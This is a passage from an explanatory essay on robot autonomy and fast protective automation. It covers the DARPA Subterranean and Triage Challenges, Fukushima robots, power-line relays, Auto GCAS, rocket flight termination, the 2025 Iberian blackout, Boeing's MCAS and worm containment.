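| MARBLE | University of Colorado | 18 | Four-legged, wheeled |
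| Explorer | Carnegie Mellon and Oregon State universities | 17 | Four-legged, wheeled |
| CoSTAR | JPL and the California Institute of Technology | 13 | Four-legged, wheeled |
| CTU-CRAS-NORLAB | Czech Technical University, Université Laval | 7 | Four-legged, wheeled, tracked |
| Coordinated Robotics | Self-funded | 2 | Wheeled, tracked |
| Robotika | Self-funded | 2 | Wheeled |

The tie-break favoured the team that scored its last point earlier. CERBERUS scored its last point with more than a minute left and CSIRO Data61 with 25 seconds left, so CERBERUS won the $2 million first prize. CSIRO Data61 ran last, a few hours after CERBERUS, and did not know what score it had to beat, according to DARPA's diary of the event.

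Carnegie Mellon University reported that Team Explorer's robots had mapped nearly the entire course, but the team came fourth. A team scored only if a robot recognised an object and got the report back to the base, and the supervisor then submitted it in time.

### A run underground

*Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues, 2022) describes the winning run. The supervisor first sent in two four-legged robots, one to the cave section and one to the tunnels. He then drove a wheeled rover by remote control to the point where the cave, tunnel and urban sections met. The rover could unwind up to 300 metres of fibre-optic cable behind it, so it gave the walking robots a radio link deep inside the course. Two more walking robots followed, one to the urban section and one to the cave.

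Each walking robot chose its own path. It used its sensors to build a three-dimensional map of free, occupied and unknown space, and an exploration program looked for paths that would reveal more of the unknown space. A second program checked each proposed path against a detailed model of the ground and rejected it if the robot could not walk there safely. In the urban section, the exploration program proposed a path through a narrow gap between two construction cones, and the second program rejected it. The exploration program never received the reason, so it proposed the same gap several times and the robot lost time.

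CSIRO's robots divided the work among themselves by auction, as Kottege, Williams and colleagues (2023) explain in *Heterogeneous robot teams with unified perception and autonomy*. Their software marked *frontiers*, the boundaries between ground that a robot could cross and ground that no robot had seen. Robots in radio range of one another could bid for frontiers even when none of them could reach the base. The value of a task to a robot was

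V = cλ^τ

where c is the task's reward, τ is the time the robot would need to finish it, and λ is a number below 1. If λ is 0.99 per second, for example, a task that takes one minute is worth 55 percent of its reward and a task that takes two minutes is worth 30 percent, so a nearby robot tends to win. The team first tried giving higher rewards to frontiers that would reveal more space. The robots then neglected narrow doorways in favour of open areas, so the team gave every frontier the same reward.

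Some robots carried radio relays and dropped them along the way to extend the network. A CERBERUS robot lowered its body and switched off an electromagnet, and a 245-gram relay slid out and raised its antenna. The team's supervisor decided where to drop each relay and used only three of the eight available, partly because he was busy and partly because the robots worked well without contact. Explorer's robots dropped relays automatically, based on signal strength and line of sight. CSIRO had written similar software but kept the decision manual, because a badly placed relay could block a narrow tunnel.

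A CERBERUS robot normally turned back along its own path when it lost contact. To let it explore farther, the supervisor gave it a time budget of between 5 and 13 minutes, after which it had to return to radio range, so a trip could last twice as long as the budget. The robot stored records of the objects it had found and sent them to the base when it regained contact.

A longer time budget lets a robot explore farther but puts more of its findings at risk. Suppose a robot gets stuck once every 40 minutes on average. It would return from a 10-minute trip 78 percent of the time, but from a 26-minute trip only 52 percent of the time. A robot that makes short trips loses less when something goes wrong, but spends more of its time crossing ground it has already mapped. Tranzatto and colleagues believe their short, frequent trips were worthwhile.

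### What the supervisor did

The CERBERUS supervisor spent most of the run checking reports of objects rather than steering robots, and this work nearly overwhelmed him. The team had set its gas detectors to respond at 1,500 parts per million, half the level DARPA had specified, and one robot sent 30 gas reports within five minutes. The supervisor scored no points between minutes 15 and 33, while he worked through the queue of reports and directed the other robots. In the last seven minutes he only chose which reports to submit.

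CSIRO's robots sent 203 reports in an hour, about one every 18 seconds, and 174 of them were false. Submitting every report automatically would have used up the 45 attempts in about 13 minutes, with perhaps six correct, so the score depended on the supervisor filtering them. He guided the robots mainly by marking areas as more or less important. He drove the two four-legged robots directly for less than 2 percent of the run, but he directed the last working tracked robot to chosen points for 54 percent of the run and drove it by joystick for another 17 percent.

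The supervisor of the third-placed team, MARBLE, intervened only five times, according to *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023), each time taking over the controls and driving a robot by video. One attempt, to get a robot down a flight of stairs, failed. Another got a robot through a foggy stretch of tunnel, which eventually led to six more points, a third of the team's total.

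According to Kottege and colleagues' summary of DARPA's analysis, the supervisor was both a "mission enabler" and the "weak link". *Modular, Resilient, and Scalable System Design Approaches* (2024) describes how CoSTAR tried to reduce the supervisor's workload with a software assistant that scheduled tasks for both the supervisor and the robots.

### Fallen and trapped robots

In each of its two practice runs, CSIRO's team lost a four-legged robot that fell on railway tracks within about ten minutes of the start. In the final, the supervisor lowered the priority of the area leading to the tracks. Even so, three of the team's four ground robots stopped working before the end.

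The first four-legged robot fell in the cave after 22 minutes, while out of contact with the base. A tracked robot came off its track after 28 minutes while turning on a mine rail, and blocked the passage. At about 30 minutes the other four-legged robot came back into range. While out of range, it had climbed the stairs to a subway platform, explored the platform and gone down the other side. It had also passed the fallen robot and collected some of its data, which it relayed to the base. It fell too, at about 40 minutes.

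That left one tracked robot. The drone on its back made it too tall for the low cave tunnel, so the supervisor launched the drone in a small cavern to get rid of it. He then drove the robot towards the two fallen ones, dropping relays on the way. It came within radio range of one of them in the last minutes, and the report that tied the score arrived with 25 seconds left. The team could lose most of its robots and still tie for first because each robot stored its findings and could pass them to any other robot that came near.

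None of CERBERUS's walking robots fell, but two became trapped when obstacles closed behind them. In both cases the software sent the robot back along its earlier path, which led into the obstacle. One robot was in contact with the base, so the supervisor cancelled the command and sent it elsewhere. The other was out of contact and stayed stuck for the rest of the run, and the supervisor did not realise that it was still working. A better rule, such as one that marked the path as blocked and planned another route, could have freed it. CSIRO's software already did something similar by heavily penalising any connection where a robot had failed to get through.

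Other teams had more basic problems. CoSTAR entered eight robots, but faults in their walking and driving systems, not in the autonomy software, spoiled the final run, according to *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025). *System for multi-robotic exploration of underground environments CTU-CRAS-NORLAB* (2021) reports that one of that team's robots explored about 150 metres of a lower floor on its own at the 2020 event, then snapped off all its relays by turning too close to an obstacle. In another run, a power cut disabled half the operator's base station, but the robots and their relays ran on batteries and continued without trouble.

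Flying robots scored no points for either of the top two teams. CERBERUS launched one with 18 minutes left, but it began to explore the starting area instead of the course because the team had not used an existing function to send it through the entrance first. A safety pilot landed it.

### Fukushima and the record of rescue robots

Robots used in real disasters have mostly had much less autonomy. In March 2011 a tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The first robots to inspect the reactor buildings, in April, were American PackBots, which operators drove by remote control. Radiation made it dangerous for people to enter, and thick concrete walls made radio unreliable.

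Japanese engineers therefore added a communication cable to their own robot, Quince, before it entered the plant that June. Nagatani, Kiribayashi and colleagues (2013) describe its missions in *Emergency Response to the Nuclear Accident at the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Plants using Mobile Rescue Robots*. Quince climbed stairs to measure radiation and photograph equipment on the upper floors. In October 2011 its cable failed on the way out of one building, and the operators had to leave the robot on the third floor.

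Later robots went into the containment vessels around the reactors, where conditions were worse. One got stuck in April 2015 after travelling about 10 metres, and the plant's owner, TEPCO, cut its cable and left it there. In February 2017 TEPCO withdrew a cleaning robot after about two hours because radiation was ruining its camera image. A week later, debris jammed a track on a robot called Scorpion, and TEPCO left that one inside too. That July, a small swimming robot on a cable took the first pictures of what was probably melted fuel in the third reactor. By April 2025, remotely operated equipment had removed two samples of fuel debris, weighing less than a gram in total, out of an estimated 880 tonnes.

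More autonomy would have done little to help Scorpion or the cleaning robot. It would also have required more electronics on board, where radiation could damage them, whereas a cable lets engineers keep most of the computing in a control room. Quince is a better argument for autonomy, because it might have escaped after its cable failed if it could have found its own way back and its mechanical parts still worked.

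Robin Murphy, an American roboticist who has taken robots to disasters since the 2001 World Trade Center attack, has collected the best records of how such robots fail. Carlson and Murphy (2005), in *How UGVs Physically Fail in the Field*, combined ten studies of ground robots in rescue and military work and found that a robot typically ran for only 6 to 20 hours between failures. If failures occur at random, a team of four robots would have an 18 to 49 percent chance of at least one failure in an hour. CSIRO's losses in the final were heavier than that, but the course was designed to be difficult.

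In *Disaster Robotics* (2014), Murphy reviewed 34 deployments and attributed about half of the mission-ending failures to human error. Operators have to infer a robot's surroundings from a narrow camera view, often when they are tired. This is a reason to let robots control more of their own movement. Murphy also found that robots often reached a disaster about a week late because the responding agency did not own one, a delay that better software cannot fix.

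### A cable instead of autonomy

A tether can give operators live control where radio fails, as it does for Nereid UI under the ice. Some tethers also carry power or help people pull out a stuck robot. At the World Trade Center, a radio-controlled robot lost contact and stayed in the rubble when its safety rope broke.

The main drawback is friction. When a robot drags a cable around corners, the pull it needs grows exponentially:

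T = T₀e^(μφ)

Here T₀ is the pull needed beyond the last corner, μ is the friction between cable and wall, and φ is the total angle of the turns in radians. With μ = 0.3, four right-angled corners multiply the pull by 6.6, and eight multiply it by 43. A robot can avoid most of this extra pull by carrying the spool and laying the cable behind it, as the CERBERUS rover did. Falling debris can still cut the cable, and the robot has to rewind it or avoid running over it on the way back. In a building with many rooms, cables from several robots can also tangle.

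Drones on both sides of the war in Ukraine unwind fibre-optic cables many kilometres long so that jamming cannot cut the pilot's control.

A tether works well for a single robot on a known route, such as the passage into a reactor vessel, but much less well for a search by several robots, because each needs its own cable and the supervisor would have to drive them one at a time. CERBERUS ran a cable to one rover near the entrance and let the other robots roam untethered.

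### From finding people to assessing them

In DARPA's next competition of this kind, the Triage Challenge, teams used drones and ground robots to find casualties at simulated disasters and assess their injuries. *Triage* means sorting casualties by how urgently they need treatment. The 2025 event included a simulated air crash by day and an attack on a convoy by night. RoboScout, a team from the University of Maryland, found the most casualties and finished second.

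RoboScout won the 2026 final of the DARPA Triage Challenge and its $1.5 million prize, as Violante (2026) reports in *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot*. The scenario was an open-air market just after a tornado, with 54 casualties, some of them in collapsed buildings, basements and cars. The team used custom-built drones and three four-legged Spot robots. According to the University of Maryland, the team's software weighs the observations from both to estimate each person's injuries.

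Lack of staff is a larger part of the problem here than lack of contact. A member of Carnegie Mellon's team says in eWeek's *Inside DARPA’s High-Stakes Challenge to Build Life-Saving Robots* that there are not enough responders for disasters with mass casualties. At one minute per person, a single medic would need 54 minutes to assess everyone in the tornado scenario, not counting the time spent walking between them. Closely supervising each robot's assessments would take up much of the time the robots save, so medics would have to rely on the robots' ranking to decide whom to see first. A wrong ranking could delay treatment for someone who is bleeding to death, whereas a false report in the Subterranean Challenge used up one of 45 attempts. RoboScout did better than its competitors, but its victory does not show that its assessments are as reliable as a medic's.

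Underground exploration software has moved into commercial use. Emesent, an Australian company that supplied drones to CSIRO's team, was already selling the drones' basic navigation software by the time of the final, and mining companies use its drones to map tunnels that are unsafe to enter. Ali Agha, who led CoSTAR, later founded FieldAI, which raised $405 million in 2025 to deploy autonomous robots at sites such as construction projects. These robots usually inspect places that their owners know well, with people nearby who can recover them. Their performance is therefore good evidence of reliability in routine use, but weaker evidence of how they would perform in collapsed buildings.

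### Decisions that can wait for contact

The competition also gave evidence about which decisions a robot should make itself. In cave tests before the final, CSIRO's tracked robots rolled over several times, mostly when an operator forced a robot onto ground that its software would not cross. The team concluded that the software drove better than a person on such terrain, given the delay and the operator's limited view. But the software was worse at choosing where to go, because it could not always tell a doorway from a gap that led nowhere, and the supervisor's guidance helped considerably.

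*Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) tested this division in 16 search missions modelled on the competition. Robots with an operator found more objects and covered more ground than fully autonomous robots, although the two performed similarly under routine conditions. Operators mainly helped by sending robots to promising areas and getting them through places where the software tended to fail.

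Underground robots therefore differ from spacecraft in the kind of supervision they lack. A robot has to place its feet and avoid walls within a fraction of a second, so an operator would often be too slow even with a good link, and can't help at all without one. But people can usually wait a few minutes, until the robot returns to radio range, to choose the next tunnel or decide whether a shape in a photograph is a survivor. Waiting uses some search time, though, and every minute may matter to someone under the rubble.

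The robots made their own decisions only about movement, mapping, recognising objects and sharing work, and engineers could test these skills in mines and caves beforehand. Even for these skills, CSIRO chose a conventional planner over a more flexible learned controller to get its 780-millimetre-wide tracked robots through 800-millimetre doorways. The learned controller had succeeded in 93 percent of simulated trials but only 73 percent of trials on a real robot. The team chose the planner because it expected the learned controller to fail in passages unlike those it had trained on. The final course had many such passages, and the robots used the planner for about a fifth of their driving time.

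A general AI model would be more useful at the base station, where it could help the supervisor sort reports by discarding obvious errors and grouping repeated sightings. The supervisor would still decide which reports to submit. The robots underground would need no additional authority, and the model would address the overload that kept CERBERUS from scoring for 18 minutes.

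## Protective automation that acts faster than people

The supervisor of an underground robot often has time to choose its next tunnel, but is too slow to place its feet. Some machines make only decisions that people are too slow to make. Engineers build each one to detect one kind of danger and respond in one or two ways. Such devices protect power lines, fighter pilots and people who live near the flight paths of rockets. They also contributed to Europe's worst blackout in two decades, and a similar device caused two airliner crashes.

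### The relay on a power line

A protective relay samples the voltage and current at one end of a line many times per cycle. One common type, the *distance relay*, divides the first by the second to get the *impedance*:

Z = V / I

On a 400-kilovolt line, each wire is at about 231 kilovolts relative to the ground. If the wire carries 1,000 amperes, the relay measures an impedance of 231 ohms. In a short circuit the voltage falls and the current rises, and the relay measures only the impedance of the wire between itself and the fault, about 0.3 ohms per kilometre. A reading of 15 ohms therefore means the fault is about 50 kilometres away.

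The relay signals a breaker to open if the impedance stays below a limit for a set time. Engineers usually set several limits, called zones. For a 100-kilometre line with a total impedance of 30 ohms, the first zone might end at 24 ohms, with no deliberate delay. It covers only 80 percent of the line so that a small measurement error can't make the relay respond at once to a fault on the next line. The second zone might end at 36 ohms, with a delay of 0.4 seconds.

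These delays coordinate the relays without messages between them. Suppose a short circuit occurs 10 kilometres beyond the far end of the line. The first relay measures 33 ohms and starts its 0.4-second timer. The next line's relay measures 3 ohms and trips immediately. Its breaker clears the fault in under a tenth of a second, so the first relay's reading returns to normal and its timer resets. If the next line's relay or breaker fails, the first relay disconnects its own line when the timer runs out, which ends the short circuit but may cut power to more customers.

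Generators near a short circuit speed up because they can no longer deliver their power. Within a few tenths of a second they may fall out of step with the rest of the grid, so the breakers have to open before an operator could react.

A relay can also respond to heavy load as if it were a short circuit. On August 14, 2003, a line in Ohio had no fault but was carrying far more current than usual at a low voltage. The impedance measured by its relay fell below the limit of the relay's widest zone, and the relay disconnected the line. The power shifted to other lines, whose relays disconnected them in turn, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost electricity. Regulators later required wider margins between heavy load and the relays' limits.

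### A fighter jet that pulls up by itself

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are distracted, disoriented or unconscious from the forces of a hard turn. These crashes cause 75 percent of F-16 fatalities, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) entered service on the F-16 in 2014.

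Its software repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover at that moment, and compares the path with a stored terrain map. The software takes control only when the margin between the path and the ground is about to disappear. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the aircraft then rolls upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity.

The height lost in the pull-up is roughly

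h = v²(1 − cos γ) / ((n − 1)g)

where v is the speed, γ the dive angle, n the pull in multiples of gravity, and g the acceleration of gravity. Fighter Sweep describes a recovery that began at 8,760 feet and 652 knots, or 335 metres per second. At that speed, a five-g pull-up from a 60-degree dive would take about 1,430 metres of height. Each second of delay before the pull would cost another 290. An aircraft can fall from 17,000 feet to the ground in about 15 seconds, and many pilots who lose consciousness are out for longer.

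The designers made the system wait until the last moment because pilots often fly low or dive towards the ground on purpose. If it intervened too early, it would disrupt their work, and they would be tempted to switch it off. Its requirements therefore ranked doing no harm first, not interfering with the pilot second, and preventing collisions third.

The U.S. Air Force reports that test flights produced 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. The formula used for Remote Agent then gives a failure rate below about 1 in 560 in the conditions tested, at 95 percent confidence.

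The system can act without pilot input, but the pilot can override it, according to Defence Blog. This resembles the veto at level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, except that the pilot can also stop the manoeuvre after it starts. Popular Science reports two cases in Nevada in which pilots fainted and the system took over at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet. Both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped complete the recovery.

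Published counts of aircraft saved differ. On an undated page, the Air Force Research Laboratory credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* gives a higher and probably later count of 15 aircraft (12 F-16s and three F-22s). The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (May 2026) reports that the system is being expanded but gives no new total. The U.S. Navy also plans to install it on its Super Hornet and Growler jets, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

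### Rockets that destroy themselves

For decades, a *range safety officer* at the launch site followed each rocket on a screen and could send a radio command to destroy it if it strayed towards people. In February 2017 a SpaceX Falcon 9 became the first rocket to launch from Florida with an onboard computer making that decision.

The computer gets the rocket's position and speed from satellite navigation and motion sensors. Many times a second, it calculates the *impact point*, the place where the rocket would come down if its engines stopped at that moment. It then checks rules loaded before launch, which may require it to destroy the rocket if the impact point crosses a line that protects a populated area, or if the rocket leaves its permitted corridor. Engineers also calculate how quickly an off-course rocket could endanger people, and another rule requires the computer to destroy the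 rocket if it has no valid position for that long. The computer can shut down the engines or fire explosive charges that split the fuel tanks.

The launch company's safety analysts write the rules for each flight, based on how the rocket might fail, where its debris would fall and where people live. The launch range's safety office reviews them. For a commercial launch, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also examines the analysis and requires the expected number of public casualties to be no more than 1 per 10,000 launches. The program that evaluates the rules can stay the same from flight to flight. NASA and its military partners wrote a common core for such programs, so engineers can test the core thoroughly once and then check only the new rules for each mission.

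Officers did this job for decades by drawing the destruct lines far enough from the areas at risk to allow for their own reaction time. Late in the ascent, each second of thrust can move the impact point by 100 kilometres. An officer who needs three seconds to respond must therefore have a line 300 kilometres before the area at risk, while a computer that responds in a tenth of a second needs only 10 kilometres. Cost was also part of the reason for automation, since the computer replaces tracking stations and staff.

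An onboard system also doesn't depend on a radio link. In May 2017, safety officials destroyed Rocket Lab's first Electron rocket, which was flying normally, because misconfigured ground equipment had lost the rocket's data.

Automatic protection also depends on how quickly the hardware carries out the computer's decision. When SpaceX's Starship lost control on its first full test flight in April 2023, the onboard computer ordered the rocket's destruction. The explosive charges fired, but the vehicle took about 40 seconds to break up. SpaceX strengthened the charges before the next flight.

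### One trigger and very few actions

| System | What it measures | Trigger | Actions | What people can do during the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance relay | Voltage and current | Impedance below a limit for a set time | Open a breaker | Nothing |
| Auto GCAS | Position, motion and stored terrain | Last moment at which a recovery would clear the ground | Roll upright and pull up | Override it |
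| Onboard rocket destruction | Position and speed | A broken safety rule | Shut down engines, fire charges | Usually nothing |

In all three systems, people make the difficult judgements beforehand, when they have time to argue about them and test the result. They decide how close to the ground is too close, or how much risk to a town is acceptable. Each device then only has to compare a measurement with the limit they chose.

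Engineers also review trips afterwards, using the voltage and current that many relays record to judge whether the relay should have acted. They can then correct its settings before the next fault. This works well when faults are separate events, but during a cascade the next trip may come within a second.

Protective devices can take only a few actions, which also makes their failures easier to contain. A relay can disconnect a healthy line by mistake, but it can do little else. The safety of an action still depends on the rest of the system. Opening one breaker is rarely a problem for a grid that has spare lines, but it is serious if hundreds of other devices are about to do the same.

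### How disconnections fed the Iberian blackout

At 12:33 p.m. on April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. The panel's final report, published in March 2026, found that a combination of interacting factors caused the blackout (summarised in ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, 2026). Protective devices acted within a few seconds of one another, and many of their disconnections made the next more likely.

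The problem was high voltage, which depends on *reactive power*, the energy that flows back and forth between the grid and the electric and magnetic fields of its equipment. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and supplying it raises the voltage. A long line absorbs reactive power when it carries a heavy current but supplies it when it carries little (Bialek, 2026, *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*). Reactive power does not travel well over long distances, so each region has to control its own voltage.

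About half an hour before the blackout, the grid had two periods of *oscillations*, in which voltage, frequency and power flows swung up and down. Operators stopped the oscillations by reconnecting lines and cutting exports to France, but this left many lines lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. Operators had also disconnected some *shunt reactors*, large coils that absorb reactive power, because the oscillations had pulled the voltage down.

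Most Spanish solar and wind plants could not correct the rise, because the rules made them absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, give the relation as

Q = P tan(arccos pf)

where P is the plant's output, Q the reactive power it absorbs, and pf its *power factor*, the fixed setting. With a power factor of 0.98, Q is about a fifth of P. Between 12:32:00 and 12:32:48, large plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts, so they absorbed about 100 megavars (the unit of reactive power) less, and the voltage rose further.

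An overvoltage relay disconnects a plant if the voltage stays above a threshold for a set time, which may be zero. The first large disconnection, at a transformer near Granada, removed 355 megawatts of generation and 165 megavars of absorption. The voltage at the substation then rose from just under 418 kilovolts to 424, according to Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025). If this raised the voltage at other plants by 3 kilovolts, a plant that had been 5 kilovolts below its relay's threshold would stay connected, but one that had been only 2 kilovolts below would disconnect too. The voltage would then rise again for the remaining plants.

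ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the findings, gives the main steps:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts disconnect near Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnect near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 megawatts disconnect in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France disconnect |

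The final link, a direct-current connection to France, disconnected at 12:33:24. Spain took up to 16 hours to restore its grid and Portugal about 12.

Many of the relays should not have tripped when they did. Spanish rules allowed the 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts, and the grid near Granada was at 417.9. But the relay there measured the voltage on the other side of the transformer, in the plants' own 220-kilovolt network. Red Eléctrica, which runs Spain's grid, infers that the transformer's ratio was still set for the lower voltages of a few minutes before. A ratio that turns 385 kilovolts on the grid into 225 on the plants' side turns 418 into 244, which would trip a relay set at 242.

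Red Eléctrica has an interest in blaming the power plants, but the panel also found that many protection settings diverged from the requirements or didn't suit the grid's needs. Some plants disconnected with no delay, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, so even a brief voltage spike could trip them. The panel also criticised the operation of the grid, finding that Spain's wide voltage range left little or no margin before plants disconnected and that conventional power stations had not controlled the voltage effectively. It could not establish why most of the plants in the third group of disconnections tripped.

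People were too slow to stop the cascade once it had started. Albustami and Taha cite the panel's finding that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds. Only about 58 percent of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32, and someone had to decide to connect the rest and do it by hand. In France, about half of the reactors can connect automatically, according to Bialek. After the oscillations, operators had asked for another gas-fired plant to help control the voltage, but it needed an hour and a half to start.

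A second automatic defence worked as designed but made the voltage problem worse. When the frequency falls, usually because generation is too low, relays disconnect pumps and then customers to restore the balance. In Spain the pumps began to disconnect at 49.5 hertz and customers at 49. The disconnections reduced the load on the lines and removed equipment that absorbed reactive power, so the voltage rose. Bialek reports that blocking them would not have prevented the blackout either. Meanwhile the direct-current connection continued to export 1,000 megawatts to France, because operators had set it to constant power to help stop the oscillations.

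Other protective systems limited the damage. When Spain's grid fell out of step with France's, relays disconnected the lines between them, and the rest of Europe saw no significant disturbance.

The distance relays on power lines usually avoid this kind of cascade, because the impedance shows roughly where the fault is and the delays give the nearest relay time to act first. High voltage doesn't show where the problem is, and it affects every plant in the area at once. If the plants' relays have similar thresholds and no delays, the plants may all disconnect together. Each relay protects its own plant from damage, regardless of how the disconnection affects the grid. Red Eléctrica considers it impossible to coordinate overvoltage protection in a grid as interconnected as Spain's.

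Engineers can still make a cascade less likely. The panel recommended that plants control voltage wherever possible, that reactors switch automatically, and that grid operators check protection settings. Portugal's larger renewable plants already controlled voltage, and Portugal had no voltage problem until the Spanish grid failed. In October 2025, Spain began to authorise its renewable plants to control voltage too. In April 2026, Spain's energy regulator opened investigations into Red Eléctrica and the large generating companies. Those investigations had not concluded when Bialek wrote in August.

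Albustami and Taha propose a program that warns operators before a cascade begins. It simulates the next possible event, such as a plant disconnecting, and calculates the resulting voltage at each relay. In tests on model grids with up to 2,000 nodes, it flagged every event that led to a second disconnection within the time a relay needs to act. To do the same on a real grid, it would need the relays' settings and local voltages. Grid operators often do not have this data, and better planning software cannot make up for its absence.

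### MCAS and one faulty sensor

A single protective function can also act repeatedly on a false reading. The engines on Boeing's 737 MAX airliner were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted farther forward. At a high *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, they pushed the nose up and made the controls feel lighter than regulations allowed. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to correct this.

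MCAS operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. If the measured angle of attack was too high, it tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It moved the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in just over nine seconds. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control column, but five seconds after they stopped, MCAS could act again if the measurement was still too high.

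Boeing had originally given MCAS a limit of 0.6 degrees and required two signs of danger, a high angle of attack and a high load on the aircraft. It later extended MCAS to low speeds, where the load is small, by dropping the load requirement and raising the limit. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight.

On October 29, 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The captain kept reversing the movement, then handed over to the first officer, whose corrections were too short. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 failed soon after takeoff and read about 75 degrees, while the right one read about 15. The crew switched off the stabiliser's electric motor, as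 Boeing had advised after the first crash, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the stabiliser back by hand. They turned the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more. The aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

MCAS could take only one action, and its design limited the size of each movement but not how often it could repeat. The stabiliser could move just under 5 degrees nose-down from its neutral position. If a pilot reversed half of each 2.5-degree movement, the stabiliser would reach that limit on the third activation. Requiring high readings to persist before MCAS acted would not have helped, because the faulty sensors kept giving them.

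The pilots had the controls to stop MCAS within reach. Boeing assumed in its safety assessment that they would recognise and correct a false activation within about four seconds. But Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual, and the faulty sensor also set off warnings about airspeed, altitude and a stall. In a simulator test in 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. The night before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. They switched off the stabiliser motor and landed safely, with the help of a third pilot travelling in the cockpit. Pilots could therefore supervise MCAS in real time, but not reliably with so little time and information.

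Human review after the first crash also failed to prevent the second. The FAA estimated that without a correction the design might cause about 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime of some 45 years, or one every three years. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing changed the software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

A simple comparison of the two sensors would have revealed the fault on both flights. It could not have shown which sensor was wrong. That was a serious problem for Schiaparelli's landing software, because the spacecraft could not land without a height estimate. But MCAS could have shut off whenever the sensors disagreed, because an airliner in normal flight can do without it.

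The FAA approved a revised version of the Boeing 737 MAX's MCAS software in November 2020. It uses both angle-of-attack sensors and switches itself off if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it can move the stabiliser only as far as the pilots can counteract by pulling on the control column.

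## Network defence at machine speed

Attackers on a computer network can switch methods as soon as a defence blocks one, whereas a relay's settings can work for years because short circuits do not change to get past them. Some network attacks also spread within seconds. Human defenders may therefore face attacks that are too fast for them and hard to describe in advance.

### The Slammer worm

The computer worm Slammer, or Sapphire, began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on January 25, 2003, copying itself through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. Microsoft had released a patch months earlier, but many owners had not installed it. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimates that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. Within ten minutes the worm had infected more than 90 percent of the vulnerable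 machines, at least 75,000 in all.

At that rate, a worm can spread from one machine to 75,000 in about 16 doublings, or less than two and a half minutes. Slammer's spread slowed after about three minutes because its own traffic had clogged the network. The congestion led to cancelled flights and failed cash machines, even though the worm carried no instructions to destroy data.

Within an hour, many network operators were blocking the worm's messages. This relieved the congestion but did not limit the infection, since the worm had already reached almost every machine it could. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against such worms have to be automatic.

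Slammer was also unusually easy to block because it used a *port*, a numbered channel for network traffic, that carried little else of importance. If it had used the port for ordinary web pages, blocking that port could have done more harm than the worm.

### How soon containment must start

An overlapping group of researchers calculated how quickly a defence must react. Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine*, describe a worm's growth with an equation from the study of infectious disease:

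di/dt = βi(1 − i), where β = rN / 2³²

Here i is the infected share of the vulnerable machines, r is the number of addresses each infected machine tries per second, N is the number of vulnerable machines, and 2³² is the number of possible internet addresses. Early in an outbreak, each infected machine finds β new victims per second.

The simulations are based on Code Red, a worm that infected almost 360,000 machines in 2001. With r = 10 and N = 360,000, β is about 0.00084, so an infected machine takes about 20 minutes on average to find its next victim.

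One defence is to block all traffic from the address of every infected machine. In simulations, this contained the Code Red worm if defenders reacted within 20 minutes, because they then cut off the typical infected machine before it passed the worm on. Another defence is to block every message that contains the worm's characteristic pattern. This gave defenders two hours to react in the simulations, because detecting the worm once is enough to block all copies.

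Defenders had far less time against Slammer. With a doubling time of 8.5 seconds, each infected machine found its next victim after about 12 seconds, so address blocking would have had to take effect before then. Pattern filtering has to start within two minutes to contain a worm that makes 1,000 attempts per second in the Code Red population. Slammer's machines made about 4,000 attempts per second but had fewer vulnerable targets, which is equivalent to about 830 attempts per second in the Code Red population. Filtering would therefore have had to start within a little over two minutes.

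These figures assume that every network takes part. When only the 100 best-connected networks filtered traffic, 0.3 percent of the routes between networks remained unfiltered. A worm making 100 attempts per second then still infected at least 18 percent of the vulnerable machines, however quickly the defenders reacted.

### Which tasks cannot wait for a person

Network defenders have several jobs, and their deadlines differ by a factor of more than 10,000.

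| Task | Typical deadline | Why people struggle to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Block a flood of traffic or a fast worm | Seconds | They react too slowly |
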